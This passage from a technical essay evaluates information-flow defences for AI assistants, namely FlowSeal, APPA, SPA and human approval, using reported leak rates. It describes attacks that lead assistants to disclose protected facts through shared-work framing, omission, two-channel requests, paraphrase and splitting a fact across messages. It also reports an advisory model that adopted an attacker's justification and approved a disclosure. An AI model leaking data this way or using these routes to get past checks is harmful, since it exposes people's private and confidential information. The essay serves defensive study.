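3. Otherwise, it gives those records and the exact draft to the checker, a language model that sees none of the conversation. The checker answers only SAFE or BLOCKED.

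FlowSeal counts all registered records as sensitive even before the assistant reads them. As a result, the labels trigger a check on nearly every message to a stranger, and the checker decides the outcome.

In the published pseudo-code, the first step lets a trusted recipient receive any message, whichever records it contains. Consent is meant to cover particular records, so an implementation has to keep a separate list of trusted recipients for each record. Otherwise, a man who lets his former wife see one appointment would also be letting her see his diagnosis.

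### What the experiments found

Shim and colleagues devised three attacks that use ordinary requests and no prompt injection. The first presents disclosure as routine shared work, the second gets the assistant to reveal facts through what it leaves unchanged, and the third makes the request in one channel and gets the disclosure in another. They ran 105 scenarios three times each, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the assistant, and used another model to judge what had leaked.

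The defences used for comparison rely on a language model's judgement. Three were sets of instructions that an earlier project had refined by repeatedly pitting attacks against defences. Another was a model that filters outgoing messages. The table shows the average percentage of protected facts that leaked and the percentage of harmless tasks that the assistant completed.

| Defence | Shared work | Omission | Two channels | Harmless tasks completed |
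|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, first version | 31.8 | 54.7 | 13.3 | 75.9 |
| Instructions, second version | 52.2 | 75.6 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| Instructions, third version | 51.8 | 69.7 | 39.7 | 60.7 |
| Output filter | 62.2 | 54.2 | 63.9 | 25.1 |
| FlowSeal | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 72.4 |

The second version of the instructions had kept the leak rates for two of the earlier project's attacks to 1.9% and 3.0%. This version tells the assistant to verify identity and consent whenever it receives a request for information. The new attacks worked because the assistant did not recognise them as requests for information, so it never began verification. FlowSeal's check works whether or not the assistant recognises such a request. FlowSeal's leak rate for the shared-work attack also stayed below 2% when Shim and colleagues replaced the assistant's model with GPT-4.1-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

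In a smaller test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the omission attack leaked 34.7% of the facts past PrivacyChecker, a defence in which a model gives advice that the assistant can ignore. FlowSeal reduced the leakage to zero. The test counted a fact as leaked only if it appeared word for word, so it would have missed paraphrases.

The harmless tasks needed no protected information. When a request did need it and the owner was willing to consent, FlowSeal disclosed only 32.7% of the records, compared with 61.0–85.6% for four other defences. Only part of this gap is explained by the assistant asking for consent less often, the reason Shim and colleagues give. FlowSeal made 0.71 consent requests per run and achieved about 46 disclosures per 100 of them, compared with about 65 for the three sets of instructions. FlowSeal is therefore much better at refusing to lower a label than at lowering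 one when it should.

Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES, and they wrongly state that it leaves enforcement to the language model. FIDES checks labels with ordinary code. A strict comparison of reader sets would have blocked sending the diagnosis to the former wife however she framed the request. It would also have blocked harmless replies from any context that contained the diagnosis, which is the problem the checker is meant to solve.

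### What the theorem is worth if the checker errs

Shim and colleagues prove that FlowSeal never sends content derived from a protected record to an unauthorised destination, "unless declassify(c, d) erroneously returns SAFE". The exception covers the hard part of the problem. If every record is registered and the code intercepts every call, the theorem gives a simple bound on the risk of a leak:

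P(leak) ≤ m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ,

where mᵢ is the chance that the assistant's i-th draft contains protected information and the checker passes it. The theorem does not limit the size of any m.

Retries increase the total risk of a leak. When the checker blocks a draft, the assistant keeps rewriting it until a version passes or it gives up. If the checker had an independent 2% chance of wrongly passing each version, ten versions would have an 18% chance of at least one leak. The checker can also be inconsistent. In one published trace, the assistant submitted a vaguer draft through the cooperative layer, and the checker returned SAFE. When the assistant tried to post the same draft, the mandatory layer, which uses the same checker, blocked it. The second result was right, but the checker could as easily have blocked the draft first and passed it second.

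Shim and colleagues also switched off parts of FlowSeal and repeated the shared-work attack.

| Cooperative instructions | Interceptor | Checker | Facts leaked (%) | Harmless tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 52.2 | 44.7 |
| On | On | On | 0.5 | 72.4 |
| Off | On | On | 8.8 | 74.4 |
| On | Off | On | 28.4 | 81.2 |
| On | On | Always SAFE | 24.9 | 79.4 |
| On | On | Always BLOCKED | 1.3 | 0.0 |

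The third row casts doubt on the claim that the cooperative layer is not critical to security. Without the layer's instructions, leaks rose from 0.5% to 8.8%, even though the interceptor and the checker were still running. This is likely because a cooperative assistant writes fewer drafts containing secrets, so the checker has fewer chances to err. The low leak rate in normal use therefore overstates how well the checker would do against a thoroughly fooled assistant.

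The last row shows the results of applying the labels with no declassification. The assistant completed none of the harmless tasks, because every recipient was a stranger and the simulated owners ignored requests for consent. Under the theorem, no facts should have leaked, but 1.3% did. Either the judging model made mistakes or some information left by a route that the interceptor missed. If the judging model made mistakes, the difference between 0.5% and 1.3% means very little.

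The theorem also applies only to registered records. In one failure, FlowSeal released a health detail that nobody had registered. The checker also checks each draft separately, so an attacker could split a fact among several messages that each look harmless. Shim and colleagues expect such an attack to be possible but did not test it. They also exclude prompt injection, although the drafts the checker processes may contain an outsider's text.

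In Bell's terms, the checker is a trusted subject, because it reads protected records and produces one bit that can affect what an uncleared person receives. A low leak rate on 105 scenarios is much weaker evidence than the demonstration Bell required for such a program. The theorem is still useful because it identifies the checker as the part that must be trusted. An outsider cannot persuade the assistant to skip the checker, and engineers can test or replace the checker without changing anything else.

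### A fact survives a change of wording

A simpler checker would look for copied text. Liu and colleagues tested such a filter on the documents they had used to study faulty labels. It removes any part of an answer that matches eight consecutive tokens (words or word pieces) in a protected source, ignoring superficial differences. The models copied passages of at least 20 tokens in 64.1–89.1% of cases without the filter and in 0.0% with it.

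An automated questioner then tested whether someone could still learn the facts. It asked up to three questions, choosing each one after seeing the previous reply, including any refusals or deletions. With Qwen3-8B answering and the filter on, the questioner recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts after one question and 48.3% after three. Three independent attempts with a 3.3% chance each would have recovered about 10%, so most of the gain came from adapting the questions. The questioner also identified the exact source document 42.5% of the time.

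People who compared answers with their sources reached a similar conclusion, judging that the filter reduced the share of answers revealing substantial content from 66.7% to 38.9% for another model, Phi-4-14B. Instructing the model to summarise the source in its own words had almost no effect on how many facts the answers revealed.

A filter that checks only for copied phrases in effect lowers the label of anything the model has reworded. Ana's company wants to protect the fact that a merger is planned, and "the two firms will combine" reveals it as fully as the memo's own sentence. FlowSeal's checker is better suited because it compares meanings and has access to the protected records. But Shim and colleagues name paraphrase as its main weakness, especially when a sensitive value is part of a longer sentence. The checker also blocks some harmless messages that merely mention a protected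 record.

The 48.3% cannot be used to estimate how often FlowSeal would fail, because the two experiments used different defences and measures. It does show that FlowSeal's tests lacked a search for questions that would get past its particular checker, although the attackers in those tests held conversations of several turns. A test with such a search would need to score the facts an attacker has learned by the end of the conversation, including those split among several replies.

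### APPA: ways around a refusal

An agent also needs something useful to do after a refusal. APPA, a system by Kravchenko and colleagues, keeps labels strict but shows the agent which registered steps could clear a blocked action. Its monitor checks each call before it runs and checks the result before it reaches the model.

Suppose Ana's assistant has read the merger memo and wants to post in Ben's channel. No further reading can help. These are the kinds of step that APPA allows:

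| Step | What it changes | Use in Ana's company |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of one exact call | No labels | The merger team approves this message to this channel |
| Registered sanitiser | Produces a new version with a lower label | A program removes every reference to the merger |
| Completed prerequisite | The record of what has happened | Staff log a legal clearance before the message goes out |
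| Label for unlabelled data | Replaces "unknown" with a label, up to a set limit | A program looks up who may read an old file |
| Separate branch | Keeps new data out of the main context | The assistant reads the memo in a temporary copy of itself |

Each approval covers one call and expires after use. If the assistant changes a word or adds a recipient, it needs another approval. The context keeps its old label, so permission to post one sentence does not carry over to the next. The approver can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, but each has a written limit on what it may approve.

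The branch has to be opened before the memo is read into the main context. A branch starts with the main context's label, so opening one afterwards achieves nothing. Like FIDES's isolated model, a branch can return a restricted type of answer, but Kravchenko and colleagues point out that checking the format "declassifies nothing". Somebody must still have decided in advance that people outside the merger team may see that answer.

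They tested APPA with three models on their 20 office tasks and on AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks involving attacks on agents. APPA completed 87–91% of runs on the office tasks and 64.2–76.7% on AgentThreatBench. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. If the runs were independent, this result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.2%. But the runs repeated a small number of task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 independent runs would be.

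Removing branches reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's completion of the office tasks from 88% to 56.5%. Two versions of Microsoft's FIDES software completed 36–46% of the tasks, while 26–35% of attacks succeeded. That comparison is unfair to FIDES because its test policies lacked many of the rules the tasks required, such as exact recipients and prior approvals. The tasks were also designed to exercise APPA's own mechanisms.

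APPA's guarantee has the same limit as a guard's. The model cannot forge an approval or go beyond what an approver may allow, but APPA cannot prevent the approver from making a bad decision. If the sanitiser removes only the word "merger", APPA will lower the label of text that still reveals the deal.

### SPA: keeping labels from one request to the next

*SPA* (2026) deals with an agent that reuses old results days later. Like CaMeL, it plans the whole task before any tool runs. It then stores the result of each tool call with its label. Later planners receive only a description of the result, such as "date of the board meeting", which an earlier planner wrote before the data arrived.

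Suppose Ana asks on Monday for the board's meeting date, which is in the merger memo. On Tuesday, she asks the assistant to post the date in Ben's channel. The new plan retrieves the stored date with its Secret {Merger} label, so the software rejects the plan before posting anything. If she asks about leave on Tuesday instead, the plan does not retrieve the date, and the memo's label has no effect. Keeping a label on each stored item therefore prevents one sensitive request from restricting all later requests.

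SPA never lowers a label. Its isolated model can summarise a document, but the summary keeps the document's label. If an answer contains something the user isn't allowed to see, the software removes that part and shows the rest. Any other violation ends the request, and the planner doesn't get a second attempt because feedback from the checks or the tools could let hostile data influence the next plan. APPA instead explains a refusal to the agent and relies on the monitor to stop any further violation.

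Girrens and Wang, who designed SPA, turned AgentDojo's tasks into conversations of two to five requests. With GPT-5.4 nano as the planner, these were the results:

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Linked requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Linked requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

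In two of the attacks counted in the last row, SPA had already rejected the plan. Planning in advance had defeated nearly every attack without the checks, so they had little left to stop. Their drawback is much clearer, because they ended about 53% of runs in the single-request test.

When an earlier request had saved a needed result, the later plan retrieved it in 95.4% of cases without label checks and 89.9% with them, so planners can reuse data they have never seen. Letting later planners read the stored data raised attack success only from 0.3% to 0.6%, but AgentDojo's attacks were a poor test of delayed attacks, as *SPA* acknowledges.

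The completion rates do not show that APPA is better than SPA, since the tasks and models differed. The designs could also complement each other. An approver could see from SPA's stored labels exactly which old documents a new message draws on, and single-use approvals would let SPA release a result without changing the stored copy's label.

### Asking a person

The value of human approval for declassification depends on exactly what the person approves. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) ties each release to the agent, the destination, the exact content, and the versions and labels of the source documents. Each release can be used for only one message, and the sources keep their labels. If someone edits the merger memo after the reviewer has approved a summary, the release no longer matches and the assistant has to ask again. Permission to reveal a secret also does not mark untrusted data as trusted,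 so a reviewer cannot accidentally approve both with one click.

Systems also differ in who reviews a request to lower a label. In FlowSeal, it is the person the records concern, while in Microsoft's prototypes it is the person using the assistant. Ana's clearance to read the merger memo does not give her authority to release it to Ben. A request to post part of the memo should go to whoever controls merger information, even if Ana is waiting for the answer.

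Frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people approve without reading. Developers who set GitHub's tools to "always allow" may have done this. Kravchenko and colleagues cite approval fatigue as a reason to avoid mandatory approvals, but they leave its effect on APPA to future work. FlowSeal's experiments cannot measure it either, because language models played the role of the owners.

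Using a model to screen the drafts reduces the number of requests, but a reviewer who sees mostly harmless drafts will get used to approving them. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 drafts, of which 20 reveal a secret. If the model misses 10% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones, it will let two secrets through and block 67 drafts, 49 of them harmless. If all 67 go to a reviewer who approves a third of the 18 real secrets out of habit, six more will get out, three times as many as the model missed.

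The reviewer in this example also never sees the two secrets that the checker passed. A company could send the reviewer a random sample of SAFE drafts, which would measure the checker's errors but not prevent most of them. It could instead require a person to approve every message that carries the merger label, which is practical only if such messages are rare.

The reviewer should see the exact text, the recipients and the source documents. The assistant's explanation is less reliable, because an outsider may have supplied it. In the live test of PrivacyChecker, the model that gave the advice adopted the justification on the attacker's page and approved a disclosure, and a hurried person could make the same mistake.

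It is better still for the assistant to rewrite the post about pay rises using only the pay review. Then nobody has to be asked to lower a label, and the merger team can keep its attention for messages that cannot be written without the memo.
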